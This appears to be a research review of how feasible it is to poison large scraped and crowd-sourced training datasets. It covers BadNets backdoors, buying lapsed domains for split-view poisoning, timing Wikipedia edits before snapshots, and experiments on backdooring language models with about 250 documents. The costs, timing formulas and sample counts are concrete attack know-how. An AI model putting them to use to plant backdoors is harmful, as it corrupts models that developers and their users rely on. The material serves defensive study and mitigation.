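# Feasibility of Poisoning Large Scraped and Crowd-Sourced Training Datasets

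## How large training sets are assembled and what poisoning one means

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. It is a practical concern because developers seldom produce all of their training data themselves. They gather pictures and text from the public web, copy websites that volunteers write, pay people to label images, and record what cars, trucks and robots encounter while operating. Each of these practices lets outsiders affect what the model learns.

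The idea is older than today's large models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that derived signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. These early attacks made the whole system worse at its job, which a developer can usually notice because the ordinary accuracy figures fall. A backdoor is more discreet. It is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in its input. The rest of the time the model works normally. (NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which makes a model err on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, with no trigger at all.)

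### The stop sign with the yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard illustration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They took a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabeled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary object detector on the originals and the copies together.

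The detector read normal signs about as well as one trained on clean data. It classified stop signs carrying the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate was 94.2% for a small picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. The squares in these tests were digital, so the researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This result shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph of one sign is too little evidence to estimate how often.

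Training adjusts a network until its answers fit the labels. The copies look like every other stop sign except for the square, so the network can fit both groups only if the square overrides the rest of the picture. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when a trigger was present.

Why did ordinary testing not expose this? A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, sets out the two quantities involved. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a test image, $y$ for its true label, $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added and $y^*$ for the attacker's chosen answer:

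$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y^*]$$

The two probabilities concern different images, so a test set without yellow squares, however large, measures only the left-hand one. If some of the poisoned copies end up in the test set, their false labels match the model's false answers, which raises the measured accuracy.

The detector with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3% on clean images and the one with the flower backdoor scored 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained detector. The averages hide a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb. But a user would need an honestly trained version of the same model to recognise these numbers as a warning.

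For models that locate objects or outline regions, Abbasi and colleagues broaden the definition of attack success rate to cover any misbehaviour the attacker intended, such as a missed object or a wrong outline.

### False labels, true labels, and how many samples

What Gu and colleagues did was a dirty-label attack: the label is false for what the sample shows. Anyone who looks at the picture of a stop sign marked "speed limit" can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack every label is correct and only the content carries the trigger. With traffic signs, the attacker would put yellow squares on *speed-limit* signs, leave the correct labels alone, and hope that the model ties the square to that class strongly enough to misread a stop sign later. (Squares on stop signs with honest labels would do the opposite and teach the model to ignore the square.)

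The clean-label version is harder to carry out because the model can learn to recognize a speed-limit sign from its shape and digits without relying on the square. Attackers can compensate by subtly distorting the images, as Abbasi and colleagues describe, or by supplying more of them. NIST also notes that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned samples, but considers such attacks the more realistic threat because the person who supplies a sample often doesn't control its label.

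"More samples" can mean a higher poison count, which is the absolute number of poisoned samples in a training set, or a higher poison rate, which is their share of the whole set. In experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models. If an attacker poisoned 250 images, they would make up 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 images but 0.000025% of a set of one billion. Keeping the rate at 2.5% in the larger set would take 25 million poisoned images.

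If an attack's success depends on the rate of poisoned examples, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more data. If it depends on the count, collecting more data gives no such protection and may even help the attacker by adding sources that nobody checks. BadNets does not establish which one matters. In its test on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, but no outsider could expect to reach that share in a set of a billion.

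### How outside data gets in

Gu and colleagues also made their attacker the *trainer*, a company to which the victim had outsourced the training or from which the victim had downloaded a finished model. The trainer could change the training settings at will, whereas an outsider can only tamper with the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the later research assumed the outsider could get poisoned data into the training set. There are four main ways to do this.

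Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses. *LAION-400M* (2021) provides 400 million image addresses with captions and other metadata, plus a tool that downloads the images. *LAION-5B* (2022) extends this to five billion images, which ten machines can download in a week. Researchers later found links to suspected child abuse material in LAION-5B, and a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs followed. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaned version.

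Each user of such a list downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainer looked at them, and receives whatever the addresses serve by then. Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for an attack that changes what a listed web address serves after the dataset's maintainer indexed it, for instance by buying a domain whose registration has lapsed. The attacker cannot add addresses or edit captions, but can still create false labels by replacing the images. For example, if the list pairs an address with the caption "speed limit sign", the attacker can serve an image of a stop sign with a yellow square there.

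Other collections are periodic snapshots of sites written by the public. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. Frontrunning poisoning means editing a crowd-sourced page just before a scheduled snapshot copies it.

Image sites can be crowd-sourced too. Mapillary, a platform for street-level photographs, accepts uploads from anyone with its phone app, and dataset builders use it heavily. According to *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024), it held about 170 million images of Germany alone in January 2024. Because the site exists to collect street photographs, an attacker can upload them like any other user and doesn't have to time a quick edit to beat the moderators.

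Fleet-collected data, meaning sensor recordings that vehicles or robots gather in use and send back for training, is much more closed. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, used 50 million training examples from the company's own driving logs, a collection with 169,000 hours of driving and 47.2 billion camera images. Outsiders have no public page to edit, but they can change the street itself, for example by putting yellow squares on signs along a route the vehicles use. The company's rules for selecting data then determine whether recordings of the altered signs reach training. Companies have slightly less control when the fleet belongs to customers. For example, comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance devices for private cars, drew the 10,000 images in its public *comma10k* set from its users' fleet.

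The last way to poison a dataset is through the labels that annotators, paid or volunteer, give to training samples. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes 100,000 street images in which human annotators marked more than 300 classes of sign. A dishonest annotator can supply the false labels that a dirty-label attack needs. Collecting several answers to the same question helps against this. For *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), researchers bought five answers to every question about a sign, so that one false answer would stand out against four honest ones.

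Volunteer projects can be more open. Anyone may redraw the labelled regions of a *comma10k* image and submit the change to the maintainers for approval. The project states publicly that it validates its model on the images whose file names end in "9.png", so a malicious contributor would know which images to leave unchanged.

### One model, from the first pictures to the road

A perception model identifies objects, regions or lanes in data from cameras, LiDAR (laser ranging) or other sensors. Suppose a developer wants a model that reads traffic signs in images from a car's front camera. The stages described here combine practices from several published systems.

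Developers usually start with a backbone, the pretrained part of a model that they adapt for a specific task. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that general-purpose image backbones are common in camera-based driving perception. One current choice is Meta's *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). Its developers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used an algorithm to select 1.689 billion of them for a balanced range of visual subjects. They added images that resembled chosen reference sets, and several public datasets, including one from Mapillary.

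Anyone who posts publicly on Instagram could therefore have placed a picture in the initial pool. The platform's moderation screens for harmful content, and a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square isn't harmful content. But the selection algorithm discards most of the pool, and this kind of training uses no labels that an attacker could falsify. The attacker would instead have to change how the network represents images with the square, which is less direct than BadNets.

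Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data from the task itself. The driving model in *MOJITO* (2026) starts from the released DINOv3 weights and is fine-tuned on driving recordings. The detector in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) is first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and one version is then trained on images from two driving datasets. If the recordings come from the developer's own fleet, an outsider can again poison them only by altering the street.

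Company systems can also be built partly on public data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component for unusual road scenes that the company trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Applied Intuition's *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* reports pretraining a driving model on dashcam footage from the internet, which means that anyone who uploads a video could try to poison the training data.

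Software now produces most of the labels for these recordings. In STELLAR, people labelled a subset, which was used to train an automatic labeller that labelled the rest. Li and colleagues trained first on the automatic labeller's higher-confidence labels, then on 600,000 segments annotated by people, and finally on 798 segments from the public Waymo Open Dataset.

Most models at the trucking company Kodiak learn mainly from automatic labels, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *How We Build AI That Succeeds In Navigating The Complexity*. Shrivastava warns that training on these labels can reinforce the current models' failures, so Kodiak relies on human labels to correct them. A labelling model with a backdoor could fail in this way by marking every recorded stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign, even though no outsider had touched a label.

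The model that labels a training set can also be trained on public data. The automatic labels in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) come from a network pretrained on Mapillary Vistas, a set of street images from the crowd-sourced platform Mapillary.

The attacker need do nothing at the testing stage, because the model will pass a benchmark that contains no yellow squares. Road trials involve further checks. Waymo runs software that flags poor driving in its fleet's records and turns those events into new training data, and a separate check on the vehicle verifies each planned path. A misread sign might therefore cause no accident, and a trigger that fired often could expose the attack.

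### What an attack has to achieve

Whether poisoning is feasible comes down to three questions, and different kinds of study bear on each.

1. Can the attacker get samples into the training set? Measurements of real datasets answer this most directly, by counting the addresses or pages an outsider could change. Developers' accounts of their pipelines show which routes are open, and recorded cases show whether anyone has used them.
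2. Do those samples implant the behaviour? Here the evidence is controlled training, in which researchers poison a dataset themselves, train on it and measure the attack success rate. Mathematical results add limits that hold under stated assumptions.
3. Does the behaviour survive later training and fire in use? This takes experiments that retrain a backdoored model on clean data, and tests with physical objects in front of real sensors. Pipeline accounts matter again, because they reveal how much retraining a model goes through.

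An attack works only if the answer to every question is yes, and a study of one question often assumes the answer to another. BadNets assumed a yes to the first, answered the second for a small dataset, and partly addressed the third. In that paper, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network retrained from a US model without a backdoor, the score fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

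Part of the backdoor survived the retraining, but it now caused a general loss of accuracy instead of the attacker's chosen answer. The retraining was also limited, since it left the network's image-processing layers unchanged, whereas MOJITO fine-tunes its whole image branch.

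## Measurements of how much public data an outsider can alter

The fullest measurements of whether an outsider can get samples into a training set come from Carlini and colleagues, who released their paper in 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They studied ten lists of image URLs and the snapshots of Wikipedia. They assumed an attacker with little money, little skill and no inside knowledge, who can read the published lists like anyone else. The figures date from 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have since gained protections. Wikipedia's snapshots also work differently now.

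### Why a list of addresses does not fix the pictures

Split-view poisoning is possible because a list of addresses and captions gives users no way to check that the image they download is the one the maintainer saw.

Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what its old URLs serve. The attacker doesn't have to know when victims will download the dataset, because the new images stay up as long as the attacker keeps paying for the domain. Criminals already buy lapsed domains for other purposes, including those of defunct banks and of code libraries that websites still load.

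The new owner of a lapsed domain controls the images but not their captions, so an attacker who needs a particular false label can use only the captions already attached to images on lapsed domains. An attacker can choose domains that offer the most images per dollar or domains whose images have suitable captions. The prices that follow are for the first approach. The second will usually cost more per useful image, although Carlini and colleagues found enough suitable captions within a $1,000 budget to run a training test, in which replacing images alone changed a model's answers.

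### What the domains cost in 2022 and 2023

To find lapsed domains, the researchers looked up every domain name in each dataset in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres in different places. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist, and as buyable if at least one registrar (a company that rents out domain names) also offered it for sale that August. They excluded names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from squatters is slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how many images $1,000 worth of domains would cover.

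The table gives their results. The last column is the size of each dataset multiplied by its buyable share. The shares are minimums because the researchers checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
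| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.27 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.27 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
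| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |

PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face contain celebrities' faces, and the other sets in the table pair images with text from web pages. The three large LAION sets together make up LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues added the three 2023 datasets to the original ten in a later version of the paper. (The text of the paper gives a slightly different range for the original ten, from 0.02% to 0.79%.)

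The old face datasets have the largest share of exposed images, because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but they are among the least exposed by number of images. An attacker with $1,000 could buy control of about 190 images in PubFig and about 750,000 in COYO-700M. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, as the experiments with 250 documents suggest, an attacker gets far more for the money by targeting the large, recent datasets.

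A new list can also contain old links, some of them to expired domains. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the researchers found that on its first day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the domains they visited early had lapsed before the release.

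An attacker with less money could still do a lot. At the prices that Google Domains quoted in July 2023, up to $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset. For LAION-400M this works out as

$$0.0001 \times 408{,}000{,}000 = 40{,}800 \text{ images}, \qquad \frac{\$60}{40{,}800} \approx \$0.0015 \text{ per image},$$

or about 680 images per dollar. The bargains run out fairly soon. With $1,000 the attacker gets about 204,000 images at half a cent each, more than three times the average price of the first 40,800.

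These averages understate the cost of small purchases. At $0.0015 apiece, 250 images would cost about 37 cents, but an attacker has to buy a whole domain, which costs more than that. The attacker also pays for many images with useless captions. Even so, money was not a serious obstacle in 2023.

### Who was still downloading

A replaced image affects only people who download it afterwards, so buying up the domains would achieve nothing if every interested laboratory had already saved its own copy of LAION-400M. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. A server recorded every request to these domains for twelve months from August 2022.

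The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests each month. Many were unrelated to the datasets, because search engines and ordinary visitors also try old addresses. The researchers therefore counted an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions. Within some period, it had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images in an average month, and 64 met both conditions.

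Other details support this reading. These visitors requested images in the same order as the randomly ordered lists, which is unlikely unless they were working through them. Also, 77% of the traffic carried the label of one version of the Firefox browser from early 2020. This label is written into the code of img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading image lists.

Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC3M had at least 29 a month, LAION-400M at least 10 and LAION-2B-en at least 7. The true total is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or fetched only part of a list, which is common with the largest lists. For example, LAION-Aesthetics is drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, so a person who downloads only the smaller set is exposed to the same lapsed domains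 but isn't counted.

The logs don't record what people did with the images. Some of the downloads may have gone into widely used models and others into abandoned student projects, so 800 is the number of opportunities for poisoning. The researchers set their server to answer every image request with "not found", as if the domain were still unregistered, so nobody received poisoned data. They also looked for signs that someone else had already carried out the attack on CC3M or LAION-400M, and found none.

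### Hashes and the images they throw away

The maintainer of a list can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. This is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file, however small, produces a different code, and constructing another file with the same code is infeasible if the hash function is sound. Write $x_i$ for the original image, $x_i'$ for the one that arrives later and $H$ for the hash function. The maintainer publishes $h_i = H(x_i)$, and the downloading program keeps the new file only if

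$$H(x_i') = h_i.$$

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of their images, and few people checked them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check the hashes. LAION-5B included hashes of the text of each image's URL and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image.

CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began to publish image hashes after the researchers warned the maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But users have to turn the option on, and the three 2023 datasets in the table were released without hashes even though the attack was already public.

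Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Legitimate websites often recompress or crop their images, or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes breaks the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online and left a third of the original dataset.

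A developer who doesn't suspect an attack has an obvious reason to leave the check off. Perceptual hashes offer a looser check. They are designed to stay the same when an image is resized or recompressed, and COYO-700M has included them since its release. They catch accidental replacements, but a competent attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

LAION, the non-profit behind the lists of the same name, computed image hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, according to its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It later used the same hashes to find links to known child abuse material without opening any of the images. LAION says that comparing hashes during a download lets in only images it has already checked.

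This protection depends on which copy of the images LAION hashed. Carlini and colleagues recommend hashing the data as first collected, before any attack. LAION-5B came out in 2022 and the hashes followed in 2023. If LAION computed them from a fresh download, the hash of any image replaced in the meantime would match the replacement.

The type of hash also matters a little. Carlini and colleagues report that the LAION datasets now carry SHA-256 hashes, whereas LAION's announcement refers to MD5, an older function. It is possible to create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker who uploaded the original image could have prepared such a pair in advance. Someone who buys a lapsed domain later would have to match the hash of an image that another person made, which is much harder.

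Re-LAION-5B contains no new links. Its links all come from web data gathered up to September 2022, so they are now more than four years old. If the pattern in the table holds, more of their domains expire each year, and more of the images that no attacker has altered stop matching their hashes.

### Fresh downloads and dead links since 2023

People still build training sets from old lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of 941 million addresses from DataComp, a large collection of image links and captions. The crawl was still running when its progress was recorded, with 372 million addresses processed. The paper tracks what share of the addresses deliver a file, and what share of the files can be opened and pass quality checks such as a minimum size. A replaced image would still pass by these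 measures if it was large and intact.

*Theia* (2026) is a smaller example. It set out to collect 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident pictures distributed as a list of web addresses. Its program checked that each file was complete and was not an error page with an image's file name. When an address failed permanently, the program took another from the 1.7 million remaining links. These checks guard against broken downloads, but they offer no protection against a new domain owner who serves a complete, valid image of something else.

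Several groups have reported how many links no longer work, though these numbers don't directly measure the danger of poisoning. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) found 1.12 billion valid addresses among the 1.39 billion in DataComp's largest set, or about 81%. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports downloading less than 90% of the images in the DataComp sets it used.

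Most dead links are no use to an attacker because somebody still owns the domain. The owner may have deleted the picture, or the site may block automated downloads. About 12% of CC3M's images had gone offline by 2023, but only about 1% were on expired domains in 2022, and $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.08%. If DataComp is similar, an attacker could control only a small fraction of the missing 19% by buying domains, but even 0.01% of its 1.39 billion images would be 139,000.

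Maintainers can avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues considered this unrealistic for most web-scale datasets because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. It becomes possible if a dataset contains only images that anyone may copy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists poisoning among the risks of LAION's dead links and uses Creative Commons images for this reason.

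*Public Domain 12M* (2024) does the same with public-domain images and keeps an archive of them. When an image has to be removed, the maintainers replace it with a similar one from about 25 million others. All users receive the same files, even if a source domain lapses. The archive doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainers copied them. The dataset has 12 million images, less than a hundredth as many as DataComp's largest.

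### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

An attacker can edit Wikipedia without buying anything, but can't control a page for long. Carlini and colleagues found that about half of the reversions in the English edition came within five minutes. The average time to reversion was 2.5 hours, because some bad edits stay up much longer. Wikipedia forbids mass copying of the live site and offers snapshots for download instead. Developers train on these snapshots, so a bad edit only has to stay up until the page is copied into one.

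In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of every month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took almost a day, at nearly the same pace each time, and Wikimedia published live progress reports. So if a program had reached an article nine hours into the previous snapshot, it would reach the article about nine hours into the next one. In symbols,

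$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which the program copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the time at which the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot.

Wikimedia did not publish the time at which its programs copied each article, so the researchers inferred it from the time stamps of edits. A program must have copied an article after the last edit in the snapshot and before the first edit missing from it. This interval was often several days long for a single article, but the programs copied articles in sequence, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed it. The estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict the next snapshot added an error of roughly 30 minutes in most cases.

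With up to an hour of uncertainty, the attacker has to strike a balance. After a late edit, the snapshot already contains the clean page. An early edit gives volunteers time to undo it before the program arrives, although about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked what happens if the attacker shifts every edit by the same amount $a$ from the predicted time $\hat{t}_i$. They estimated the share of edits that would end up in the snapshot as

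$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\right) \cdot \left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\right).$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article $i$, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The last bracket is 0 if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 1 otherwise, so late edits are not counted.

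The formula is deliberately conservative about the attacker's chances. Suppose the program copied an article at some point between 9:00 and 9:50. An edit at 9:05 counts as a failure, even though the program may not have copied the article until 9:40. An edit at 8:55 counts as a success only if it survives until 9:50. Under these rules, the best choice of $a$ gave $\mathcal{A} = 0.065$, or 6.5%.

It is more useful to read Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% figure for Wikipedia as the average chance that one timed edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of articles an attacker could poison, which is how they describe it. Poisoning that share would require editing every article in the English edition within about a day, and the researchers agree that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would probably interfere. Poisoning 250 articles would take about $250 / 0.065 \approx 3{,}850$ edits.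 That many edits would be conspicuous, though an attacker could improve the odds by choosing neglected articles or by repeating edits that volunteers had reverted.

The estimate uses past edits because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. They collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by searching the comments for phrases that usually accompany them. They also chose the best value of $a$ with hindsight, which slightly favours the attacker. Records of everyday vandalism can't show how quickly volunteers would react to thousands of coordinated edits. Subtle changes might last longer than the average bad edit, but making many at once might alert everyone.

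The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Small editions take less time to copy, and the pace varies less, so the copy times are easier to predict. Some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, may be easier to poison than their low estimates suggest. People edit them so rarely that the copy times are hard to determine, and the cautious formula then yields a very low minimum.

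Frontrunning is a less direct way to poison camera models than buying domains, because these snapshots supply text. It is more relevant to language models and to the language side of models that combine text with images.

### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Frontrunning works only if the attacker knows when the page will be copied, or if nobody has time to review it first. Carlini and colleagues proposed a way to prevent each of these conditions.

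Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order and spread the work over a longer period. The attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole run to be sure of success. If volunteers need $\Delta = 2.5$ hours on average to find vandalism and the run lasts 24 hours, the protected share is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{t_n - t_0} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%,$$

where $t_n - t_0$ is the length of the run. This assumes that the attacker can't keep putting the edit back from other accounts.

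Wikimedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About 90% of eventual reversions occur within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as waiting five minutes. The delay matters little for training data, which is often months old before anyone uses it. Someone would have to decide which editors to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither remedy helps if the change looks harmless to a human reader.

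### Wikimedia's new snapshots

Wikimedia has since changed its snapshot system for other reasons. In January 2026, it decided to publish files from a new system, known internally as Dumps 2, and to stop making mid-month copies (Wikimedia, 2026). A developer confirms in Wikimedia's *SQL metadata files problem* that the snapshot on the 20th of each month has ended, so an attacker now has about half as many chances a year to poison a snapshot.

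According to Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, the new system keeps a table with the current text of every page and updates it daily. Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes how the snapshot is exported from this table on the 1st of the month. Because the system doesn't visit the articles one after another, an article's place in the queue should no longer determine which version ends up in the file, and the 2022 formula for predicting copy times doesn't apply.

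This does not necessarily prevent frontrunning. A bad edit that is live at the table's last update before the export could presumably still be included, so an attacker would have to predict the time of that update instead. A daily update might even give the attacker the same deadline for many articles. The project's stated aims are simpler code and greater reliability, and Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* adds guaranteed service levels. None of these requires a random order or a waiting period for moderators to correct edits. The original plan, Wikimedia's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allowed a delay of up to two days, but as a limit on how out of date the files could be. A delay protects a snapshot only if corrections made during it reach the final file.

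Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes the SHA-256 hashes that come with the new files. Users can check these hashes to confirm that a file arrived as Wikimedia produced it, but a file that already contained a malicious edit when Wikimedia produced it would also pass this check.

Parts of the old system also remain in use. On its download page, Wikimedia describes the old XML snapshots as deprecated and directs visitors to the new ones. But in the January discussion a developer said there was no plan to remove the old system's "pages-articles" file, which contains the articles without talk pages or past versions. Anyone who trains on that file still relies on the older process. Wikimedia has moved that process to different computing infrastructure since 2022, so its timing may have changed. The 6.5% is best treated as a measurement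 of the 2022 system, and it could be too high or too low for either current system.

### Common Crawl and street photographs

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web, is harder to protect than Wikipedia. Web pages have no trusted original, nobody moderates the whole web, and a legitimate page may change completely from one month to the next. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but they leave the details to future work. This rule would force an attacker to run or corrupt many sites, though it would also discard legitimate images that appear on only one.

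Common Crawl matters for image models because LAION took its links and captions from it. If somebody builds a new list from a recent crawl, the new owner of a lapsed domain has more control than with an old list, because the captions come from the text of the web pages, which the owner can also write. However, the attacker no longer has a published list showing which addresses will be included, and the maintainer's filters also apply to the poisoned image. LAION-400M, for instance, kept only pairs whose image and caption scored as similar under an existing model. In split-view poisoning, by contrast, the attacker swaps the image after this filter has run.

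The measurements of domains and snapshots are of little help for street-level photographs. Mapillary hosts its users' pictures itself, so no lapsed domains are involved, and an attacker doesn't need to time an upload to the minute. The useful numbers would be how many pictures one person can upload before anyone objects, and how likely a dataset builder is to choose them.

Mapillary held about 170 million images of Germany in early 2024. If a dataset builder drew 100,000 of them at random, each would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of selection, and an attacker would have to upload some 425,000 pictures to get 250 into the dataset. But builders rarely draw at random. A team that wants traffic signs looks for pictures with clear, varied or unusual signs, and an attacker who knows this can supply them. The attacker could then need far fewer uploads, and the number would depend more on the team's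 selection rules than on the size of the platform.

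## Experiments on language models: how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

An attacker who can get only a few hundred samples into a training set can't plant a backdoor that needs a million. The most complete measurements of how many samples a backdoor needs come from language models, which researchers can train from scratch on text they have poisoned themselves. Until 2025, such studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data.

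Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this share at 0.1%. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments) each. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, training them first on good example answers and then to prefer better answers over worse ones.

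The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private text) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false fact. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive the chatbot training, but the other three did. The gibberish backdoor turned up to 100% of answers into gibberish.

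Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus would take one billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison that large a share through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of one public corpus. They multiplied this by the 6.5% success rate of timed edits to estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the corpus, assuming the attacker edits every article.

The gibberish backdoor also worked when the poisoned share of the training data was much lower, down to 0.001%. Because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.001% was always one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the backdoor's success depended on the share of poisoned tokens or their number.

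### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained each version three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

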